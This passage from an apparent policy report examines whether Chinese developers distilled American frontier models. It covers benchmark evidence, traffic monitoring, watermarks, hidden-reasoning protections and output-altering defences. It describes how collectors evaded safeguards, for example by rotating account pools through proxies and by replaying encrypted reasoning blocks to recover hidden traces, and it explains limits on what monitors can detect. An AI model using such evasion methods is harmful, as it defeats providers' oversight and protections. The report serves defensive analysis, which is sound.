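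Epoch's scores also limit how much any late addition could have achieved. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 on 20 April. At the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 calculated for Moonshot, the company would have reached about 154.3 by mid-July. K3 scored 3 points more than that, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the same rate. Those 3 points include the effect of everything new in K3, including its size, which is nearly twice that of DeepSeek V4. The margin of error on K3's score is almost as large as the 3-point difference.

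The Decoder reported that K3 came first in a ranking of front-end code by human preference but solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which some American models score close to 90%. In small-scale experiments, mathematics was the skill that passed most easily from teacher to student. If Moonshot had relied heavily on American outputs, one might therefore expect K3 to do better on FrontierMath, although competition problems are a poor guide to research-level ones.

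K3 was also weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards against hacking requests switched off, and did not estimate an overall lag for K3. The Decoder offers distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests on their public models, and a distiller can't collect answers that the teacher refuses to give. But a company that hadn't trained its model for hacking would get the same result.

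### The autumn of 2026

In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot, and it added more defences in October. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. If the Chinese developers depended on the outputs of American models, their next models should have been late or disappointing.

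Reuters seemed to find such a case. Its report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), said that Z.AI was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month. Two people familiar with the matter described the plan, and one of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The article concludes that the American companies' efforts "have slowed Chinese AI development", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one anonymous person's account of a partial cause.

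On 19 November, a second American measure, a Commerce Department rule, began to require licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Chinese developers had used such centres to train on Nvidia chips they could not import. On 1 December, the department said that some operators already providing these services had until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

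The rule probably did not cause the original delay. A model due in November would have been nearly finished when the rule took effect, and existing operators may not have been required to stop. Data centres might have turned Chinese customers away in anticipation, but the source who blamed the safeguards mentioned the rule only as a reason for further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Moonshot estimate in the same article concerns only computing power. A person close to the company expected the usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

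The remaining explanations are the safeguards and ordinary delay. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.AI built its latest releases, and companies often miss their dates when they train a model that much larger. Reuters also published its report before November was over. Epoch's release dates show little sign of a general slowdown. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Z.AI released a new GLM model every 51 to 83 days. It then released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 in the 160 days to 23 November, or one every 80 days on average.

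GLM-5.4 fits poorly with the distillation explanation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Lin that measures against distillation would first affect intermediate releases, which depend on post-training, while limits on computing power would affect the long pre-training runs behind new flagships. Yet Z.AI released its intermediate model and delayed its flagship. The safeguards may have made GLM-5.4 worse, but Z.AI claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Independent scores would help settle this.

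Lin's article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were disrupting distillation, but disrupting some accounts doesn't cut off the supply of model outputs. A company that had already saved a large set of answers could keep training on it for months. Evidence from the autumn therefore mainly shows the value of fresh outputs from the newest models, and is much weaker evidence about distillation as a whole.

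### Separating distillation from the other causes

Several other explanations fit K3 and its Chinese competitors at least as well. The most obvious is computing power. Moonshot trained a far larger model than its predecessors, and Lin quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who says Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Another is better algorithms. Moonshot credits new designs for K3, and Z.AI does the same for GLM-5.4. These are the companies' own claims, but Moonshot publishes its weights, so outsiders can examine K3's design and test its efficiency.

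Open research helps every follower. A company that knows an approach has worked elsewhere can skip many failed experiments without seeing any answers from the model that used it. scaling01 notes that catching up may be easier than leading because the leaders have already shown which direction to take.

Some of the apparent progress may not be real. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought K3 was somewhat brittle in a way that suggested tuning to the benchmarks (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). Anthropic competes with Moonshot and accuses it of distillation, but the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish included no tests of hacking and little serious mathematics, the two areas where outsiders later found K3 weak. In CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the choice of benchmarks moved the model's apparent lag by six months. Distillation can itself produce benchmark gains that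 don't carry over to new tasks, so the two explanations overlap.

Remler and Hayum's ideal experiment would train the same model with and without the distilled data. A supplier would also need a third version, trained on outputs from an open-weight teacher. With scores $S$ on tests that none of the developers had seen, the effect in months would be about

$$\text{months gained} = 12 \times \frac{S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{without}}}{14}$$

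The difference in results between the two teachers would matter most to the supplier, because it shows what access to the closed model adds to what anyone can already download. The version without a teacher should also get the money and chip time that the others saved by not making their own data, or the experiment would exaggerate the benefit of having a teacher.

An American developer could avoid most of the expense by post-training one of its own older pre-trained models. This would leave out pre-training but cover post-training, where distillation probably matters most. The developer already has the closed teacher, the data and the right to use both. The experiment would give an estimate in points from a large model, and neither side of the dispute has such an estimate.

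Without such an experiment, the companies' next releases offer weaker evidence. Triolo says that Z.AI and DeepSeek have been adapting their training to Huawei's chips, so the computing rule should hurt them less than it hurts Moonshot and Alibaba. If all four slow down equally in 2027, lost access to American outputs becomes a more likely cause. If only Moonshot and Alibaba slow down, the chip shortage becomes more likely. But each company releases only a few major models a year, and Epoch's interval for K3 is 5 points wide, so an effect of one or two months would not show in this comparison.

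## Whether a supplier can detect distillation by a state customer

Benchmark scores rarely show whether a developer has distilled another model, so a supplier would need more direct evidence. It could search its own traffic for signs that someone is collecting answers, or examine the recipient's finished model for traces of the supplied model's outputs. American developers have the most practice with searching traffic, but only against collectors using false identities, which a recipient state would not need.

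### Finding collectors in the traffic

In February 2026, Anthropic described the pattern it looks for as a very large volume of similarly structured requests concentrated on a few skills. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts fit this pattern. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to spot attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

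Detecting a distillation campaign doesn't reveal who is behind it. To identify the operators, Anthropic used request metadata, related network addresses, signs of common infrastructure and reports from industry partners. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different kinds, which reached Claude by different routes.

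Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, with much larger counts. It reports over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about eighty times DeepSeek's February total. DeepSeek may have started collecting far more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting its collection. If the new count is right, DeepSeek is not the minor collector it appeared to be in February.

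The US agencies recommend much the same methods in their joint advisory. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they advise developers to compare each account's use with its subscription, flag new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, and compare timing and behaviour across groups of accounts. According to The Next Web, some collectors send requests through resellers that strip out identifying metadata, and they switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to a proxy network does not link it to a single company.

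Developers would detect more distillation if they pooled what they know. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the major Western laboratories pledged earlier in the year to work together against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for this, but its brief doesn't explain how members exchange signals about particular accounts. Security Management reports that a White House memo in April promised to share government information with the companies and help them coordinate. But SecureWorld found no established mechanism for competitors to share at the level the agencies want, and the agencies did not specify who would convene one or what legal protection participants would have. This gap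 would matter under a bargain with several suppliers, because a state could split its collection of model outputs among them.

### What the requests alone reveal

If collectors remove every link between their accounts, a developer can see only what each account asks. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used a public collection of real chatbot conversations to test how much these requests reveal. Khilar's monitor converts each account's requests into a numerical summary of their topics and compares it with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks. It looks for groups of accounts that have drifted in the same direction and raises an alarm if a group stands out more than groups of ordinary users did in the past.

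Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with collectors that each sent as many requests as a typical user, and ran the final version of the monitor once on 17 weeks of data not used to design it. The monitor caught collectors who worked through ready-made sets of problems in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none. When the collectors mixed in natural questions, one version of the monitor still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks. Small student models trained on answers from campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42% as much as a student trained on answers from an easily detected campaign.

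The collectors made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in these tests, far more than a real platform would have. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught them and kept false alarms low. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes another test, which is applied to whole periods of traffic. Khilar ran it with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6%.

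The monitor works better when combined with evidence that links accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could find nearly all the others, although Khilar set the thresholds for that experiment with hindsight. A developer that has traced some accounts through a shared payment card could use those accounts' requests to find the rest.

A more basic problem is that the monitor detects groups asking about the same unusual things, whatever their purpose. When Khilar simulated honest users running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the alarm went off in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Khilar also shows that no monitor of requests can escape this problem. If honest groups that behave exactly like the collectors appear in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and the developer accepts false alarms in a fraction $\alpha$, then

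$$\text{chance of detection} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such honest groups appear in one week out of five and the supplier tolerates a 1% false-alarm rate, the best possible test would catch the collectors 5% of the time.

Khilar worked alone, studied consumer chat instead of API traffic, and had to treat each network address as an account. But the negative results are believable, partly because Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published them all, including the 74 that failed.

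### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false flags when collectors are rare. Suppose a developer has one million honest accounts and 500 that are collecting answers for distillation. Its detector catches 90% of the collectors and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. It flags 450 collectors and 1,000 honest customers, so the share of flags that are right is

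$$\frac{0.9 \times 500}{0.9 \times 500 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{450}{1{,}450} \approx 31\%$$

The detector could wrongly flag only one honest account in 20,000 if nine in ten of its flags are to be right. Adding a second, independent check is easier. If checking for shared payment details or network addresses clears 95% of the wrongly flagged customers and still flags 90% of the collectors, 50 honest accounts and 405 collectors remain, and 89% of the flags are right. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. It also says it requires some users to verify their identity, which lets honest customers clear themselves.

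A state customer changes this calculation. There would be few recipients, so collectors might not be rare among them, but the second check would stop working because a government's accounts naturally share a payer, a network and a country. Honest states would also test the model heavily before relying on it, and again whenever the supplier updated it.

If four of 20 recipient states are distilling, a detector that catches 90% of distillers would flag between three and four of them. If honest states' testing also sets it off 80% of the time, as the simulated testing did in Khilar's experiment, it would flag about 13 of the 16 honest states too. Only 22% of its flags would be right, compared with 20% if the supplier picked states at random.

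### A customer with a right to ask

A supplier would also learn little from the volume of requests. If ten million people in a country each send five requests a day, they send about 18 billion a year. The million reasoning traces priced earlier at $200,000 would be about 0.005% of those requests. Even if each trace were ten times as long as an ordinary answer, the traces would make up only about 0.05% of the text.

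Khilar's analysis gives a theoretical limit on how much a customer can hide. If a share $p$ of its ordinary requests would be useful to a distiller anyway, then among $n$ requests it can add roughly

$$m \approx \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\,\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

more useful ones before even an ideal test would notice. In Khilar's data $p$ was 1.48%, so a group sending 1,640 requests a week could add only 51 in twelve weeks. For the country above, with the same $p$ and $\alpha$ at 1%, the limit is about 50,000 a year, so in theory a supplier could notice a million. But ordinary use would already include about 270 million useful requests, and the extra million would raise that by less than 0.4%. A change in the school timetable could easily have a bigger effect.

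However, the state can distill the model without sending any extra requests. It can save the answers that its engineers, students and civil servants get in their work, and train its own model on the useful ones. The supplier would see only genuine questions from ordinary users.

The supplier would also have no record of how the customer behaves when it is honest. Khilar found that detection fell sharply for every version of the monitor when collectors built up their activity slowly during the weeks it used to learn what was normal. A state that began collecting on the first day of supply would have the same advantage.

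Many governments would refuse close monitoring for good reasons. Anthropic's September report describes requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude from their own users. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. A recipient state that read the report would conclude that its supplier could study its police and defence work and might publish a description of it.

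Such a state would probably ask for zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep the content of requests. Anthropic found that a platform had used zero data retention to hide the requests of dozens of life-science researchers in places where Anthropic does not sell Claude. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner companies that offered the same arrangement. The supplier could still count requests. It might also keep topic summaries like those in Khilar's monitor and delete the text, but a summary of what a defence ministry asks about is itself sensitive.

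The supplier could still look for two signs of distillation in a state's traffic. The first would appear if the state collected answers through disguised accounts outside its allocation, perhaps to avoid limits on use. The supplier could then look for the same links between accounts that exposed the Chinese companies. The second is requests with no plausible official purpose. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reference that stands in for Claude's hidden reasoning, started a new session, and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. A tax office might ask the model to explain a decision, but it would have no need to recover the hidden reasoning this way.

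### The trade in conversation logs

A state could also get a model's answers from other people's conversations. Anthropic says that proxy services often save exchanges without their users' knowledge and sell them to developers. The Chinese company SenseTime bought such logs. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to run its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware thinks buying logs will be harder to stop than direct collection, because the original users were legitimate.

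Logs are poorer training data than answers to well-chosen prompts. Xiaomi saved conversations between customers and its own models, and started most of its replays to Claude when a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. It then used Claude to reconstruct the software those customers had been working on and to clean up the conversations for training. The student models also learned much less from Khilar's evasive campaigns, including those based on real users' prompts. But Khilar gave each student only 3,000 examples, and a state can make up for poor examples by using many more.

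A recipient could easily get logs. It could require local companies that resell the supplied model to hand over their records, or pool records with other recipients. It could also buy logs of a newer model than the one it was given, which would directly undermine the supply lag. The supplier cannot detect any of this from traffic alone, so it would need to look for evidence in the model trained on the logs.

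### Marks in the finished model

A text watermark replaces a model's random draw of each token with a choice that depends on a secret key and the preceding few tokens. The schemes developers prefer leave the probabilities unchanged on average, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can check whether a text matches the key's choices more often than expected by chance. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Claude models released since August 2026 watermark their text.

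A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the word choices the watermark favors. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, reports detecting this preference even when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark. A model that had never seen the watermark would have had a one in 100,000 chance of producing so strong a result. But just checking the student's writing for the watermark doesn't work, because too little of the watermark remains.

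More sensitive tests require more access. *TextSeal* (2026) runs the teacher's original answers through the student and records the student's most likely token at each point, so the supplier needs both the answers and the student model itself. Students trained on the watermarked answers improved about as much as those trained on unmarked ones.

Chang and colleagues, at Meta, need only to ask the suspect model questions. They feed its answers to a small reference model and calculate how that model's parameters would have to change to make the answers more likely. They do the same for text that the teacher wrote under the real key and under many decoy keys that were never in use. After removing the changes that any model trained on the subject would have in common, they rank the keys by how closely each matches the suspect. With $M$ decoys, the probability that chance alone would rank the real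 key so high is

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of decoys that match at least as well})}{M+1}$$

With 999 decoys and the real key at the top, $p$ is 0.001.

Chang and colleagues tested watermark detection on 1,200 student models trained on mathematical reasoning. With false positives limited to 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45% when it depended on three tokens. The best earlier test that used only queries detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Compressing the student or training it with reinforcement learning did not remove the watermark, but further training on unmarked text weakened it. The largest student had 8.2 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a national model many times that size.

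This kind of test works much better than traffic monitoring for a small group of recipients. In the earlier example of 20 states, at the lower detection rate of 45%, it would identify about two of the four distillers, with a less than 2% chance of wrongly flagging any of the other 16.

That calculation covers only false positives that arise by chance. If a country's schools, newspapers and offices write with the supplied model, its websites will contain a lot of watermarked text, and a permitted domestic model trained on those websites could pick up the watermark without any deliberate distillation. The result for 5% of fine-tuning data suggests that a small share of watermarked text might be enough, though a broad pre-training run would probably dilute the watermark. Using a separate key for each recipient, or separate keys for a recipient's public services and its API, would help the supplier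 work out where the text came from.

Relaying could also produce a misleading result. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes sent their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. An auditor who queried such a service would find Claude's watermark because Claude had written the text, but this would not show how the company had trained its own model.

Relaying or chatbot text copied onto the web could explain why some models identify themselves as other models, as Qwen-Max did in the study Cheung cites. A careful developer can also remove such statements from its training data with a simple search. A model that identifies itself as another company's product is worth investigating, but this is weak evidence of distillation.

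Text watermarks cannot reveal distillation by a recipient that uses the supplied model only to grade a student model's attempts, because the student model never sees the supplied model's writing. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that scores can also carry a watermark. The watermark follows a code that the researchers chose, and it appears in the form of the student model's answers and in the way it solves problems. It survived continued training, but targeted attempts to remove it weakened it. A supplier would also have to consider whether watermarked scores were still fair enough for a state that used the model to grade school exams.

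A supplier that hasn't watermarked its model's output can test whether a suspect model resembles its own. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some small models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. A suspect whose score resembled the first group's was probably distilled. The test caught every distilled model at a 2% false-positive rate, but the study used only one teacher and one small student design. The auditor also needs the probabilities the suspect assigns to text it didn't write, which an API seldom provides. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compares written answers alone, and finds that distillation makes it harder for programs to tell student from teacher, although some difference remains. Similarity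 is weaker evidence than a watermark, because two models can resemble each other after learning from the same third model.

### Which signals survive under each form of supply

| Form of supply | Signals in the traffic | Marks in a student model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Strong if the supplier runs the service, since scripted use stands out from typing | Watermark in the text |
| API | Weak, except for disguised accounts and attempts to extract hidden reasoning | Watermark in the text; possibly a mark in scores |
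| Model hosted in the recipient's territory | None without logs; perhaps only totals | Watermark in the text while the seal on the machines holds |
| Downloadable weights | None | None that the supplier can rely on, since the recipient controls how the model picks its tokens |

Watermarks matter most when the recipient hosts the model locally, because the supplier may see no traffic at all. They are also easiest to lose in that case, because a recipient that broke the model's seal could produce text without them.

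### Evidence to show a third party

Other parties to the bargain would want to check a supplier's accusations, but they can't do so from published counts like Anthropic's. A supplier could disclose totals, timing and the share of near-identical requests without revealing anyone's conversations, but an honest evaluation of the model would produce similar figures.

Prompt templates would be more convincing evidence of distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between tags before answering. The collector wrote that instruction, so a supplier could show it to an auditor without revealing what users had typed. This would not help against a state that saved ordinary answers and added no instruction.

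A watermark test requires the least disclosure. The auditor can write the questions, put them to the suspect model and generate the decoy keys without records of anyone's use of the supplied model. The supplier should deposit its key with the auditor before supply begins, so that the recipient can't accuse it of choosing a key to fit the result. Anyone who has the key could use it to forge watermarked text, so the supplier would have to trust the auditor and perhaps retire the key after the test.

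Such a test would show that the model had learned from the supplier's outputs, but not whether the government had collected them, bought them or found them on the web. The test also requires querying the model, so if the recipient kept its distilled model inside a ministry, no outsider could test it unless the agreement gave inspectors access.

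## Whether outputs can be made poor training material

A supplier that can't tell which recipients are distilling could try to make its model's outputs less useful for training, either by holding back part of what the model produces or by changing the answers. Developers already hold back some output, which does little harm to honest customers. Changing the answers harms those customers far more, and in most tests so far it has hardly hindered distillers.

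### What a supplier can hold back

Many developers have stopped returning the probabilities behind each token. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that APIs once commonly offered them, and that providers cut back because outsiders might extract parts of the model. Some honest customers lose a useful tool as a result. For example, an office that sorts applications automatically could use low probabilities to decide which ones a person should read. The gain in protection is probably modest, since Hong and colleagues' checklist method taught a student model more from text alone than matching the teacher's probabilities did.

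Hidden reasoning matters more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and withhold the full trace. Most customers lose little, because they want the answer, which can still include an explanation. Summaries even benefit them slightly, because they reportedly keep models from leaking sensitive details such as memorised passwords, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026). Customers who want to audit the model lose most, because a summary may leave out the step they were looking for.

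On an API, the provider encrypts the full trace and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request, so the provider doesn't need to store it. Customers can't read the encrypted block, but until recently some could recover the text by moving the block to another conversation or to a weaker model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 attempted extractions from over 4,000 users in July 2026 but did not say how many succeeded. Independent researchers found the same kind of weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer exploit it after telling the companies.

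### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Anthropic responded by tying each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, the API now returns an error if a block is sent back with any change to the instructions, tools or messages that preceded it. This applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation-related abuse on new accounts. On some models, only the account that produced a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic has also stopped older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning of recent models.

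Some honest developers have to rewrite their software. Programs that run long conversations often shorten the earlier parts to save space, insert reminders or swap tools partway through, and these changes can now cause errors. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped instead, but the model then continues without it and can use significantly more tokens. Anthropic offers replacement features, still in beta, for the most common cases. People who use its finished products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything. Customers also benefit, because unchanged conversations are cheaper and faster to process and a leaked transcript no longer exposes the reasoning inside it.

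Anthropic also improved the classifiers it uses to spot attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* gives the fullest account of Anthropic's 12 October announcement. The classifiers work in two stages and cover Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack them, then closed the gaps they found. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the two-stage design as used against other kinds of misuse. The first classifier uses little compute and reads everything. It passes anything suspicious to a second, more accurate classifier that uses more compute and makes the final decision. If the first flagged 5% of honest requests and the second cleared 99% of those, 0.05% of honest requests would be blocked.

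The remaining measures make repeated attempts harder or more expensive. Anthropic bans networks of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting, and limits usage by persistent offenders. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

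Anthropic estimates that these measures together have made the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1% and compares the system's robustness to that of its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. It acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences.

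Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these figures. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so a fall could also mean that collectors had found a way to avoid detection. The range is also wide, which matters because a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains, as the Frontier Model Forum observes. A campaign that would once have collected 10 million traces would still get a million after a 90% cut, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its own students. After a 99% cut, it would get 100,000. The collector could also go to another supplier, which Anthropic's measurement would not show.

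### OpenAI's comparable claims

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports similar results from an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request and adapted to what the system did. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that OpenAI used six attacker models. When they tried to extract reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

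If every attempt had the same chance of success, a collector who once needed about two attempts per trace would now need 500. Collecting a million traces would then take 500 million attempts, which would be hard to hide. But these rates are averages over the attacks OpenAI thought of, and a collector would use whichever one worked best. Testing with adaptive attackers is more demanding than replaying a fixed list of known attacks.

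OpenAI has made changes much like Anthropic's. It ties reasoning to the conversation history and discards it if someone rewrites an earlier message. Older models can no longer read the reasoning. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs.

Both companies' figures measure how well they keep the full trace hidden, not how much a student model learns from what customers can still see.

### What the visible outputs still teach

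Javaheri and colleagues argued in September 2026 that earlier studies judged defences too soon, because they measured the student model immediately after distillation, whereas a serious developer would continue with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation made the student more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes reliable. A student therefore needs only rough guidance from the teacher, so imperfect training data is much more useful than it first appears.

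To test the summaries, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on approximate reasoning reconstructed from what customers can see. The teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they also trained students on the full hidden traces, obtained through a weakness they disclosed to the companies. After reinforcement learning, the students trained from summaries performed about as well as those trained on full traces. In a parallel test with an open-weight teacher, the summary-trained student was behind straight after distillation but caught up.

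The student was small and the tests covered only mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues also avoided the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons and partly because they couldn't afford reinforcement learning on anything larger. A frontier model's summary may leave out more of what makes its reasoning valuable. The researchers think the same approach would work for long coding tasks, where tool calls and intermediate messages reveal a lot, but didn't test it.

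In an internal study, OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the final responses, summaries and tool use that a customer would see. After the initial fine-tuning, the copy that saw the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when both copies had the most computing power tested per problem, and the other copy did better with less, OKDiario reports.

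OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills, but its results support only the narrower claim that protection helps at the top end of performance. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its protections matter, so the study's evidence against them is more believable than its evidence for them. That evidence also fits what Javaheri and colleagues found with much smaller models.

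Both results suggest that Anthropic's 90% to 99% cut in collected reasoning would hinder distillation less than its size implies. Hiding full traces should hold back a recipient that can only train by imitation, because its student doesn't get the later training that makes up the difference. It would do less against a recipient that can run reinforcement learning, which takes little hardware for models of moderate size (about seven weeks on 64 chips for a 32-billion-parameter student, on the estimate given earlier). The measures also don't stop a recipient from using the supplied model as a grader.

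### Changing the answers

A provider could go further and alter what the customer receives. It might reword the answers, cut them short, or slip in some that are wrong. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine versions of these defences, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general tasks. Jiang measured the protection by the share of its score that a student keeps when the defence is on, and the cost by the share of quality that customers lose:

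$$\text{student keeps} = \frac{S_{\text{student, defended}}}{S_{\text{student, undefended}}} \qquad \text{customers lose} = 1-\frac{S_{\text{teacher, defended}}}{S_{\text{teacher, undefended}}}$$

where $S$ is the score on a given test. A good defence would make both numbers small. The table gives the raw scores for six cases, with the customers' scores worked out from Jiang's loss figures.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, coding | Customers' answers, mathematics |
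|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 5% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 91.5 | 75.4 |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Working removed, final answer only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

With 30% of the answers wrong, mathematics scores fell by 18 points for customers and about one point for the student. The student's general conversation suffered slightly more, with its score falling from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Jiang convincingly explains that rewording failed because a student can learn the same thing from a changed answer if it is still correct and has the same meaning.

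Removing the working was the only defence that seemed to protect anything, and that result looks unreliable. Jiang applied each defence to answers the teacher had already written. Deleting the steps from a finished answer can't make its conclusion wrong, yet the customers' score fell from 78.4 to 12.6. The procedure probably lost or garbled many of the final answers, in which case the student did badly partly because it trained on damaged data. Removing the working also goes further than hiding a reasoning trace, since customers whose provider hides the trace still get an answer with its explanation.

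Jiang's negative results also have a weakness. The table leaves out the student's scores before distillation, so readers can't tell how much the undefended student learned. If it learned little, no defence could have looked effective. This seems most likely for coding, where the student scored between 89 and 94 with or without protection. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, both from Alibaba, with a collector who asked each question once and used every answer. The defences might work better on a student from another model family, but a more careful collector would be harder to stop.

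*Antidistillation sampling* is a subtler way to alter answers. Its objective is to produce text that still leads the customer to a correct answer but makes a student worse when it trains on that text. The provider keeps a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and at each step changes the odds of the next token:

$$\tilde p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{\log p_i}{T}+\lambda\,\Delta_i\Big),\qquad \Delta_i=\frac{\log s_i(\theta+\varepsilon g)-\log s_i(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

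Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $s_i(\theta)$ is the probability of the same token under the stand-in with parameters $\theta$. The direction $g$ is the change to those parameters that most quickly makes the stand-in worse at a chosen task, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. So $\Delta_i$ is positive when a slightly worsened copy of the stand-in gives a token a higher probability than the original does. The provider favours such tokens, and a student that learns to imitate them should drift towards the worsened copy. The strength $\lambda$ sets the balance between harming the student and harming the customer, and at zero the model behaves normally.

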